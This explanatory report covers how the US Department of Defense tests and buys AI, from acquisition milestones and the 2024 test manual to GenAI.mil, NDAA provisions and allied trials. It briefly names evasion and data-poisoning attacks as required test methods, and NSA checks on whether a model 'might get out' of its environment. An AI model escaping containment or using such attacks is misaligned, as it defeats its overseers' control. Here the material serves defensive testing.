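Major American programmes have formal milestones at which officials decide whether to continue. Milestone A starts work on reducing technical risk, B starts detailed design and development, and C starts low-rate production. A later decision allows full-rate production. Faster purchasing routes replace some of these milestones with decisions about prototypes or software releases.

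Test evidence should become more complete from one milestone to the next. At milestone A, the Department of Defense wants officials to know whether the plans, ranges and simulations are adequate to test the AI. By milestone C, they should have test results for the model inside the complete system and know the remaining risks. For full-rate production, they also need a plan for maintaining the datasets and testing the product throughout its life. A programme that spends its whole data budget on the first competition will have little evidence to present at that stage.

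### Operational testing and the December 2024 manual

Before operational testing, officials review the developmental test results and the remaining risks. Under the guidebook, officials reviewing AI are expected to look especially at unpredicted behaviour and at large changes in performance after small changes in conditions. If the vehicle finder's recall fell sharply at one sun angle, testers would have to explain how the operational test would handle the drop. Soldiers also need a safety release before they can take part, and much of the evidence for it comes from earlier tests.

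The Department of Defense manual of December 2024 sets the rules for the operational tests themselves. It applies to AI bought through any of the Pentagon's acquisition routes and gives programme managers and testers several duties:

- The programme manager must give operational testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications.
- The manager and the testers must appoint a trusted agent, who helps to build and maintain the test datasets. The testers hold back the independent set from the developer.
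- The test strategy must include data cards, similar cards describing the models, and plans for evaluating how people and the AI work together.
- Test plans must explain how the test data relate to the training data, and when and how often developers retrain the model, including during the test.
- Tests of how well a system survives attack must include methods aimed at AI, such as evasion and data poisoning.

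The manual also tells testers to help shape the contract, so that they get the trained parameters and enough detail about the training to check the developer's results. They can do this only if they join the programme before the army signs. A tester who arrives a month before the trial has a right to ask for the training data, but the contract may not require the vendor to supply them.

The manual requires metrics such as precision and recall but sets no general pass mark, leaving each programme to define the levels it needs. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it covers the vehicle finder but not the dogfighting AI on the X-62A or chatbots such as ChatGPT.

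After the trial, the programme faces another review before fielding. According to the guidebook, this review checks whether the system complies with the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons and whether the plans for monitoring it are good enough. The guidebook also recommends fielding in phases. For example, the army could give the finder to two platoons for three months while analysts keep watching the video to count the vehicles it misses.

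### Retesting after each update

Under the manual, a programme must set out in advance what will trigger new operational tests after fielding. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version if problems occur. The first check on an update can be quick, because the army can run the new model on saved images and compare its results with the old model's.

Suppose vendor A delivers an update that finds 368 of the 400 vehicles, up from 364. It finds 16 that the old version missed and misses 12 that the old version found. Ten of those 12 are in dust, where the update finds only one vehicle that the old version missed, so recall in dust falls from 25 out of 40 to 16 out of 40. An army that checked only the total would install the update, even though it makes the product much worse in dust, which was already its main weakness.

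Frequent updates create two statistical problems. The first is false alarms. If each harmless update has a 5 percent chance of failing by bad luck, twelve monthly updates have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The army can deal with this by retesting a failed update on fresh images. The second problem is a slow decline. If the rule allows each version to be up to 2 points worse than the last, a year of updates could lower the score by up to 24 points without any update breaking the rule. Testers should therefore also compare each update with the version the army originally accepted.

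The army can keep the hidden images useful for testing by telling the vendor only whether a routine update passed, and giving detailed results from a separate development set.

### The gap in purchasing guidance

Much of this procedure comes from guidance on testing, and guidance on buying AI has been slower to appear. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and no concrete plans or timeline for producing it. The Army, Navy and Air Force also had none of their own, although military officials thought such guidance would help. GAO asked 13 private companies how they bought AI, and some stressed the need to negotiate data rights and intellectual property.

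The Pentagon accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, one for the Pentagon as a whole and one for each of the three military departments. In updates through May 2025, GAO rated the Pentagon-wide recommendation as partially addressed and the other three as open. The Pentagon had published a general AI strategy and was reviewing a draft decision aid, while the military departments were mostly waiting for it to act first.

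Lieutenant Sean Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that the gap persists. He points out that the Air Force has a detailed guidebook on buying AI, but the guidebook is informal and programme offices use it inconsistently. The services also have no common standard for how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force approved a model that predicts engine failures and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results. Some repeat testing would be justified because a ship's turbine works in different conditions, but the Navy could save money by starting from the existing evidence.

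A January 2026 GAO review covered 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon. Agency officials told GAO that early testing and continuous evaluation were among the main challenges. GAO recommended that all four agencies require officials to collect lessons from such purchases systematically, and the agencies agreed.

### ChatGPT and the 30-day target

The Pentagon buys commercial language models differently, as finished products that millions of people already use and that their makers may replace within months. GenAI.mil, the department-wide portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would follow, and the Pentagon launched it on 31 August, 203 days later.

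Public accounts of what happened in between describe security testing. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defence official who took part in such tests and called the process "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds a separate environment for the model. The National Security Agency then looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out. ChatGPT was accredited at Impact Level 5, which according to Vincent is the highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data.

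This accreditation is evidence that the environment can protect a logistics officer's files, but not that ChatGPT will summarise them correctly. The Department of War recommends the product for planning, policy, logistics and administration, but its announcement gives no test results for these tasks. The department may have run such tests without publishing them. Officials told Nextgov that they don't want to use the portal's models for combat, which limits the damage from mistakes, but an error in a transport plan can still leave a unit without fuel.

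Test scores didn't decide which companies joined the portal, either. Vincent reports that Anthropic's Claude was due to join until the company insisted on contract terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War aims to make the whole process much faster. It wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. Officials must remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not set by law. These could presumably include some in the Pentagon's own test manuals.

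Much of the work during ChatGPT's 203 days went into building the first environment, so the figure is not a fair measure of how long an update would take. But Courtney reports that permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months in all three services. The Army may need separate approvals for its office networks and for devices in the field. Courtney thinks the board will help only case by case, after a delay has occurred, and proposes a standing certification system with several levels of risk.

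There is a good argument for fielding a new model quickly. Suppose the old model makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of summaries and the new one in 7 percent. If staff produce 100,000 summaries a month, a five-month delay means 15,000 more summaries with serious mistakes. But this assumes the new model is better at military summaries, which the army can't know without testing it.

Thirty days is enough for some tests but too short for most exercises with real staffs, which take months to organise. A team can run a fixed set of questions in a day or two, have experts check a sample of the grades in a week, and spend another two weeks on red-teaming. A reasonable approach would be to release a new model for low-risk work once it passes the quick tests, and keep the old one for more important tasks until the slower tests are complete. The vendor would have to agree to keep the old version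 running.

Under the strategy, the Pentagon will decide what to fund mainly by measuring how much people use each AI system after release and how it affects missions. Usage is a weak measure of quality, since people may like a tool that writes fluently but gets facts wrong. The strategy calls for one kind of test before purchase, benchmarks for "model objectivity" (by which it means truthful answers free from ideological tuning), but doesn't specify a metric.

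### Requiring benchmarks before award

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a much broader requirement, under which any vendor that wants to sell AI to the Pentagon would have to put its product through standard tests before a contract is awarded. The Pentagon would build the tests into Tradewinds, its existing marketplace for buying AI quickly, and an internal team would attack the products using classified knowledge of likely threats. Purchasing officers would attend workshops on interpreting the scores. A central repository would store the results so that programmes could use each other's findings.

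The memo suggests adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research, and notes that evaluating an advanced model can cost millions. Even at $1 million each, $20 million would pay for only 20 evaluations a year, while evaluating every monthly update from three vendors would take 36. The same money would pay for many more tests of narrow products like the vehicle finder, or many more short tests of routine updates.

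Vendors will tune their products to any test that decides contracts. Hiding the test images prevents them from memorising answers, but they will still know roughly what the army measures. Tuning does no harm if the test resembles the mission, because a vendor that works to improve performance in dust will deliver a product that is better in dust. The harm arises when the test leaves something out. For example, if only recall counts, vendors will lower their confidence thresholds and operators will get too many false alarms. The army can reduce this risk by scoring both missed detections and false alarms, changing some of the test conditions each year and having a red team look for weaknesses outside the fixed tests.

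A compulsory test might also shut out small firms. Suppose entering costs $200,000 in engineers' time, computing and security clearances, and six equally good firms compete for a contract worth $1 million in profit. Each can expect to earn about $167,000 on average, which is less than the cost of entering, so a small firm would sensibly stay away. If the army supplied the computers, a development set and help with the wrapper, the cost might fall to $50,000 and the firm would have good reason to enter. The army could also start with a cheap automated round and pay the finalists for their time. A blind test can favour small firms, because a company without a famous name or contacts in the Pentagon can win on its score. The risk to small firms is therefore a much better reason to pay for entry than to drop the test.

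Fixed minimums are harder to justify over several years. A required recall of 70 percent in dust might be ambitious when the army sets it and far too low three years later. It could also become impossible to meet if the enemy adopts better camouflage, and the army would then have to reject every product, including ones that would still help. The memo calls for continued benchmarking after purchase, which would at least show when a minimum is out of date.

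The army can set minimum scores for one competition and give them an expiry date. For the next competition, it can run the product already in service on the new images and measure how much better the new products are. This avoids the vagueness of a comparison with human analysts, because the army tests every product on the same vehicles. But it should keep an absolute limit on dangerous mistakes, since a new product that confuses fewer ambulances with armoured carriers than the old one may still confuse too many.

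## Who builds and oversees shared test infrastructure

A good hidden test set or simulator costs more than most programmes can afford on their own. In the United States, several organisations could build them for shared use, but no single office is responsible for doing so.

| Organisation | Main role in testing | What it could offer the vehicle-finder programme |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's AI office | Develops general tools for testing models | Software such as the JATIC tools |
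| The developmental test office | Writes guidance for tests during development | Advice on the test plan |
| The operational test office | Oversees operational tests and reports to Congress | A judgement on whether the trials are adequate |
| The Test Resource Management Center | Plans and invests in shared ranges and test technology | Instruments and better ranges |
| The Army, Navy and Air Force | Own most of the ranges and carry out the tests | Drones, crews and a place to fly |
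| Vendors | Build the products and often their own simulators | The model and perhaps its training data |

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 so that someone outside the services would judge their tests. DOT&E wrote the December 2024 manual on operational tests of AI, but it doesn't usually run trials itself. An Army test organisation would fly the vehicle finder, and DOT&E would review the plan and the results if the programme were on its oversight list.

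### Why programmes duplicate tools and data

Congress funds individual programmes, so a programme manager has little reason to spend money on anyone else's. If the vehicle-finder team spent another $300,000 on documentation and extra sensors to make its dataset useful to other programmes, those programmes would get most of the benefit, while the team's manager would have to explain the higher cost.

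Spending rules make this worse because Congress generally votes separate funds for development, purchase and maintenance, while a test set needs new images through all three stages. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed letting the Pentagon use any of these funds at any stage of a software product's life. The proposal is in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an early part of the annual defence bill.

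Sharing also requires permission. A tool approved for one office's network may need new approval for another, and a vendor may own the images that a second programme wants to borrow. Some teams probably build their own tools because they don't know what already exists. The same House text would give the Test Resource Management Center 180 days to set up a digital list of test facilities that the Pentagon could use, including those of universities and companies. Each entry would describe the instruments and name a contact for booking.

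### What the ranges lack

In August 2023, around the time that the National Academies criticised the Air Force's arrangements, researchers presented a study of gaps in the national infrastructure for testing AI. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025, gives a more recent account of what is missing. It covers all weapons, but several of the gaps matter for AI.

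DOT&E wants the Pentagon to invest in a "credible synthetic range" for autonomous systems, which would test their software and hardware in a simulation of real operating conditions. Making the simulation credible is difficult because it needs repeated checks against live results. The office warns that adversaries are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon is developing validated, detailed models of them. When some recent electronic warfare programmes for ships went through operational testing, only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies were available.

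Physical targets are scarce too. DOT&E wants ranges to have enough movable mock-ups of enemy air-defence vehicles, with realistic reflections, coatings, camouflage and decoys. A vehicle-finder team could photograph the same mock-ups for its test set if they look realistic to a camera as well as to radar. DOT&E also wants permanent test environments for unmanned systems, with dedicated radio frequencies and instruments that record the systems' effect on a mission.

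These requests come from an office that wants better ranges, so they don't show that each item is worth its cost. But they show that a shared software library would leave much of the problem unsolved, because two test sites can't use the same mock-up on the same day, as they can with copies of a program.

### Cuts to the operational test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. The order described some of the office's work as redundant and not required by law, and put the savings at more than $300 million a year. Most of the savings must come from contractors and other spending, since the 48 lost posts would have to cost over $6 million each to account for the full amount.

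Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless. A smaller office can still do its job if it previously duplicated the services' work, but it has fewer people to examine each programme and is less likely to have a machine learning specialist.

In its report, DOT&E says it plans to study the Pentagon's whole test workforce to understand the impact of recent reductions and find gaps in expertise, including in emerging technology. It also says that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes people skilled in software integration and data analytics. Doing such a study before deciding which posts to cut would have been more useful.

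The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1507, which bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests unless it first gives Congress a certification. DOT&E says it needs more of these teams, and that cyber testers need more expertise in attacks and defences that use AI.

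### The law of December 2025

The US Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and two of its sections deal with shared testing.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), Congress ordered the Pentagon to form a team under the head of its AI office to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The team includes technology and purchasing officials from the services, the Joint Staff and the regional commands. The framework must contain performance standards, test procedures, documentation and security requirements, and time periods for validating models. It must also require deeper assessments for riskier uses, so a model that drafts leave forms need not go through the same tests as one that marks targets.

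*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025) sets up a task force under the same official for sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where people can try AI without affecting working systems. The task force must find out what users across the Pentagon need, list the sandboxes that already exist and match them to those needs. It must also look for ways to speed up network approvals and buy licences jointly.

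| Deadline | What Congress required |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Set up the sandbox task force |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team |
| 1 August 2026 | Brief Congress on the task force's goals |
| 1 January 2027 | Name lead organisations for different uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |

The last two dates are only seven months apart. If the Pentagon had 60 major systems and waited for the framework, it would have to assess about two a week. For some systems, it would probably only review old test reports.

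A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, supports the Pentagon's operations or administration, and is connected to an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. A department-wide chatbot would easily have enough users, but the vehicle finder would not if 100 platoons had three operators each, even though its mistakes could kill people. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) similarly point out in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users, and that the law doesn't make clear how far the framework applies to systems below the threshold.

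They also note that Congress set no minimum level of performance. That choice seems right, because a figure in a statute would soon be out of date. But the law also doesn't require anyone to build a reference dataset or testbed, so the team could meet its deadline with a document that requires every programme to use representative data but leaves each one to collect its own.

Sandboxes could help, since Congress told the task force to consider common needs for computing power, models and datasets. A shared sandbox would suit development sets and practice runs, but if developers use it, the army would still need a separate system with different staff to hold the sequestered test set and do the final scoring.

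The first three deadlines had passed by December 2026. Congress asked for briefings to its defence committees but didn't require the Pentagon to publish anything about meeting these dates, so progress is hard for outsiders to judge. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the Pentagon had set up the steering committee on advanced AI, which was due in April under section 1535, but that committee is separate from the assessment team and its apparent delay doesn't show that the team was late too. The framework, which is the product testers need most, is not due until the middle of 2027.

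A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 120 days to update its purchasing processes so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That deadline fell in early October 2026, eight months before the framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone would coordinate the purchasing update and the framework. If nobody does, the team may write its test procedures for a purchasing process that has already changed.

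### The fiscal 2027 bill

*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the next defence bill on 8 December 2026. The bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), had not yet become law. It includes a section on the Test Resource Management Center's list of facilities and on regional test hubs. In May, the House had proposed letting the centre choose where to put such hubs, taking into account whether a region offers realistic threats and conditions. A hub in a dusty region would suit the army that needs another 140 images of vehicles in dust.

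Other sections cover test corridors for small drones, an alternative testing route for certain programmes, DOT&E's deputy directors, and the availability of DOT&E's annual reports.

The House's May draft also contained a rapid deployment framework for AI models, meant to put them on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. This would write the goal of the January 2026 strategy into law. The AI office would set up standard steps for bringing in a vendor's product, test its security, reuse earlier approvals where possible and keep a register of each version's performance. The proposal covered only central platforms that serve many parts of the Pentagon, such as GenAI.mil, so it wouldn't have applied to software built into a drone.

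The draft required the framework to comply with existing law, policy and guidance on testing. This protection is limited because the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that aren't set by law. If the board waived part of a test manual, a quick deployment could skip that part and still comply. The draft also told the AI office to measure how long it takes to evaluate and deploy a system, and to report to Congress every year on progress towards 30 days. It would have been sensible to require a second measure, such as the number of serious faults users found after deployment.

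According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the Senate's version would have put the review process for autonomous weapons and AI into statute, with requirements for validation and testing and a central record of incidents. The board could not then have waived those requirements. The record would also have helped people who build test sets, because they could have added the conditions of each real failure.

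*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate congressional bill from October that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

### One central testbed or several

The main argument for a central testbed is that it would make results comparable. If the Army and the Navy score vehicle-detection models with the same data, metrics and settings, the Navy can use the Army's results. The Pentagon would also need fewer specialists, who are hard to hire, and a vendor would write only one wrapper. DOT&E wants lasting capabilities that can be accredited for use across the department.

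A central testbed can also be cheaper if enough programmes use it. Suppose a programme can build its own for $2 million, while a shared one costs $8 million plus $500,000 to adapt it for each programme. With four programmes, separate testbeds cost $8 million and the shared one costs $10 million. With ten, the figures are $20 million and $13 million. The shared testbed becomes cheaper at six programmes, provided they all use it and don't keep their own as well.

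Supporters of service-run testbeds can reply that adapting shared tools is most of the work. Tests of a submarine's sonar and a drone's camera have little in common beyond the software that records the scores. The services own the ranges, know their missions and hold much of the secret data about threats, and their own teams can fix a problem faster than an office that serves everyone. Relying on a central office is also risky. After the AI office's move in 2025 and renaming in 2026, a programme that had built its test plan around JATIC might reasonably worry about who would maintain the tools.

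Separate testbeds can also reveal flaws in one another. If every service had chosen its radar classifiers using MSTAR, all of them might have bought products that recognise the grass around a vehicle instead of the vehicle itself. A second dataset, collected by another team at other sites, would probably have exposed the problem.

A central office can provide some components and the individual services others. Interfaces, data cards, run logs and statistical methods depend little on the mission, so the central office can supply them once. Ranges and mission data fit better with the services, as long as each service records its data in the common format and lets the others use them. The case for a central test is much stronger for products that several services buy, such as language models. Even then, it would be worth paying a second team to build a smaller test set independently.

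### Faster fielding and independent testing

Basumallik and colleagues quote the case for speed in Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If better software would warn convoys about ambushes, soldiers may die while it waits for a test, and an enemy who fields new software every month will keep doing so in the meantime. Real missions also expose faults that no test range would have shown. The services already have their own test organisations, so another layer of review can look like duplication.

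The case for independent testing rests on incentives. A vendor wants to be paid and a programme manager wants to finish on time, so even honest ones have reasons to choose easy conditions and stop testing after a good result. An independent tester who uses data hidden from the developer has less to lose from finding a fault and doesn't share all the developer's assumptions. Users can't always find the faults themselves, because some are hard to see in the field. For example, if the software marks an ambulance as an armoured carrier and a crew fires at it, the crew may never learn of the mistake.

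A rough calculation illustrates the dispute. Suppose new software would save an average of four vehicles a month but has a one in ten chance of hiding a fault that would lead to the loss of 60 vehicles before anyone noticed. The expected loss from the possible fault is six vehicles.

| Test | Vehicles lost through delay | Expected vehicles saved by finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One month, finds half of such faults | 4 | 3 |
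| One month, finds 80 percent | 4 | 4.8 |
| Three months, finds every fault | 12 | 6 |

Only the second test is worth its delay. If independent testers with good data find 80 percent of faults and developers find half, independence justifies the one-month delay. The three-month test is perfect, but its delay outweighs the benefit here. If the fault could cause the loss of 600 vehicles instead of 60, the expected loss would be 60 vehicles. The three-month test would be the best of the three, with a net saving of 48 vehicles compared with 44 for the second test.

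Each side is right about some systems. Speed matters more when the existing product is bad, mistakes do little harm and users notice them quickly, as with a tool that drafts routine letters. Independent tests matter more when a fault is severe or hard to see. Fielding in phases reduces the harm from visible faults, because only a few units encounter them at first, but it helps much less with rare or hidden ones.

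Besides independence, delays also arise when testers join late, have no right to the training data or have to wait for a range, each of which can take months. More ranges, earlier contracts and a ready testbed would shorten these delays while keeping the independent check. Cutting the number of testers might even lengthen them, if the remaining staff have a queue of programmes to review.

In section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 law, Congress told the Pentagon to weigh how much its requirements for contractors would slow AI down against how much they would reduce security risks. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favour speed. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress wanted the fiscal 2027 bill to include strong safeguards for safety, ethics and legal duties.

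### Allied test sites

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its rules for dependable AI in a November 2024 directive, JSP 936. It covers AI throughout its life, including testing, and requires each part of the ministry to have a named senior officer responsible for AI. The ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, runs trials and develops methods, while a private company, QinetiQ, operates many of the test ranges under a long-term contract. American programmes usually use ranges run by a military service, so British ones may need to check more carefully whether the operator has a commercial interest in the product being tested.

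The closest real counterpart to a shared test of AI that finds vehicles is the first AI trial under AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Dstl hosted it at Upavon in Wiltshire in April 2023. The three countries put their AI on a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles, which looked for real military vehicles, including tanks and a self-propelled gun. The teams retrained some models during flights and exchanged models, which showed that one country's model could run on another's aircraft. The governments published little about accuracy, so the trial is better evidence that the countries can work together than that any of the models performed well.

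In a later resilience trial in Australia, called TORVICE, testers attacked the communications and navigation of robotic ground vehicles to see whether the vehicles could continue their missions. Trials like this are especially valuable to share because few countries have large areas where they can jam signals without disturbing civilians.

NATO's innovation programme, DIANA, gives start-ups access to a network that had 182 test centres in 28 countries by March 2024. Most are existing laboratories and ranges. NATO also has a maritime research centre at La Spezia in Italy, with ships for testing underwater robots and sensors. These sites can help a company find faults, but a good result doesn't oblige any NATO member to accept the product.

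The European Defence Agency has worked mainly on common concepts. Its white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, published in May 2025, covers standards, human factors and ways to verify and validate military AI. The paper may help European armies write similar requirements, but it doesn't provide a dataset or a place to run tests. The European Union's AI Act doesn't provide these either, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

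### Why allies repeat each other's tests

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to sharing a test set, because giving it to anyone else, even an ally, increases the chance of a leak. If each of five holders independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking the set in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is nearly 10 percent.

Sharing technical data about a weapon can require an export licence, even when the recipient is an ally. Since September 2024, a US exemption has allowed approved organisations in the AUKUS countries to exchange much of this data without separate licences, though it excludes a list of technologies. Vendors may also object to sharing, because a detailed report on their product could reach a foreign competitor.

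Even an ally that receives the results may not be able to use them. Suppose the British army finds that a detector has 90 percent recall over wet grass at 1,000 metres. An American unit going to a desert needs to know about dust, and may use a different camera or a different rule for counting a detection as correct. If the British report scores each condition separately, the Americans can reweight the scores for the conditions they also expect to face, but they can't calculate a score for dust if nobody tested it.

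Getting officials to accept foreign results is also a problem, because each country accredits data for its own uses and an official who accepts a foreign result takes the blame if it turns out to be wrong. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon's team to write procedures for using assessments by other American agencies, but doesn't mention allies.

The testing of conventional weapons offers a partial precedent. The United States, Britain, France and Germany have agreed on common procedures for many tests of vehicles and ammunition, so that one country can use another's data instead of repeating the work. A similar agreement for AI would have to specify the metrics, how much a predicted box must overlap the labelled one to count as a detection, how to treat repeated frames, and what the data card must contain. It would also need a way to identify the exact version of the model tested.

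Allies can avoid moving the most sensitive data by moving the models instead, as the AUKUS teams did. Each country would keep its own hidden test set, run the others' models on it and return a score for every condition. The vendor would have to trust a foreign laboratory with its product or use one of the new methods for double-blind tests. The buyer could then fly 100 encounters of its own as a check. If the British score was 90 percent, an American result of 87 would be well within the margin of error, but a result of 70 would give the Americans good reason to run the full test themselves.
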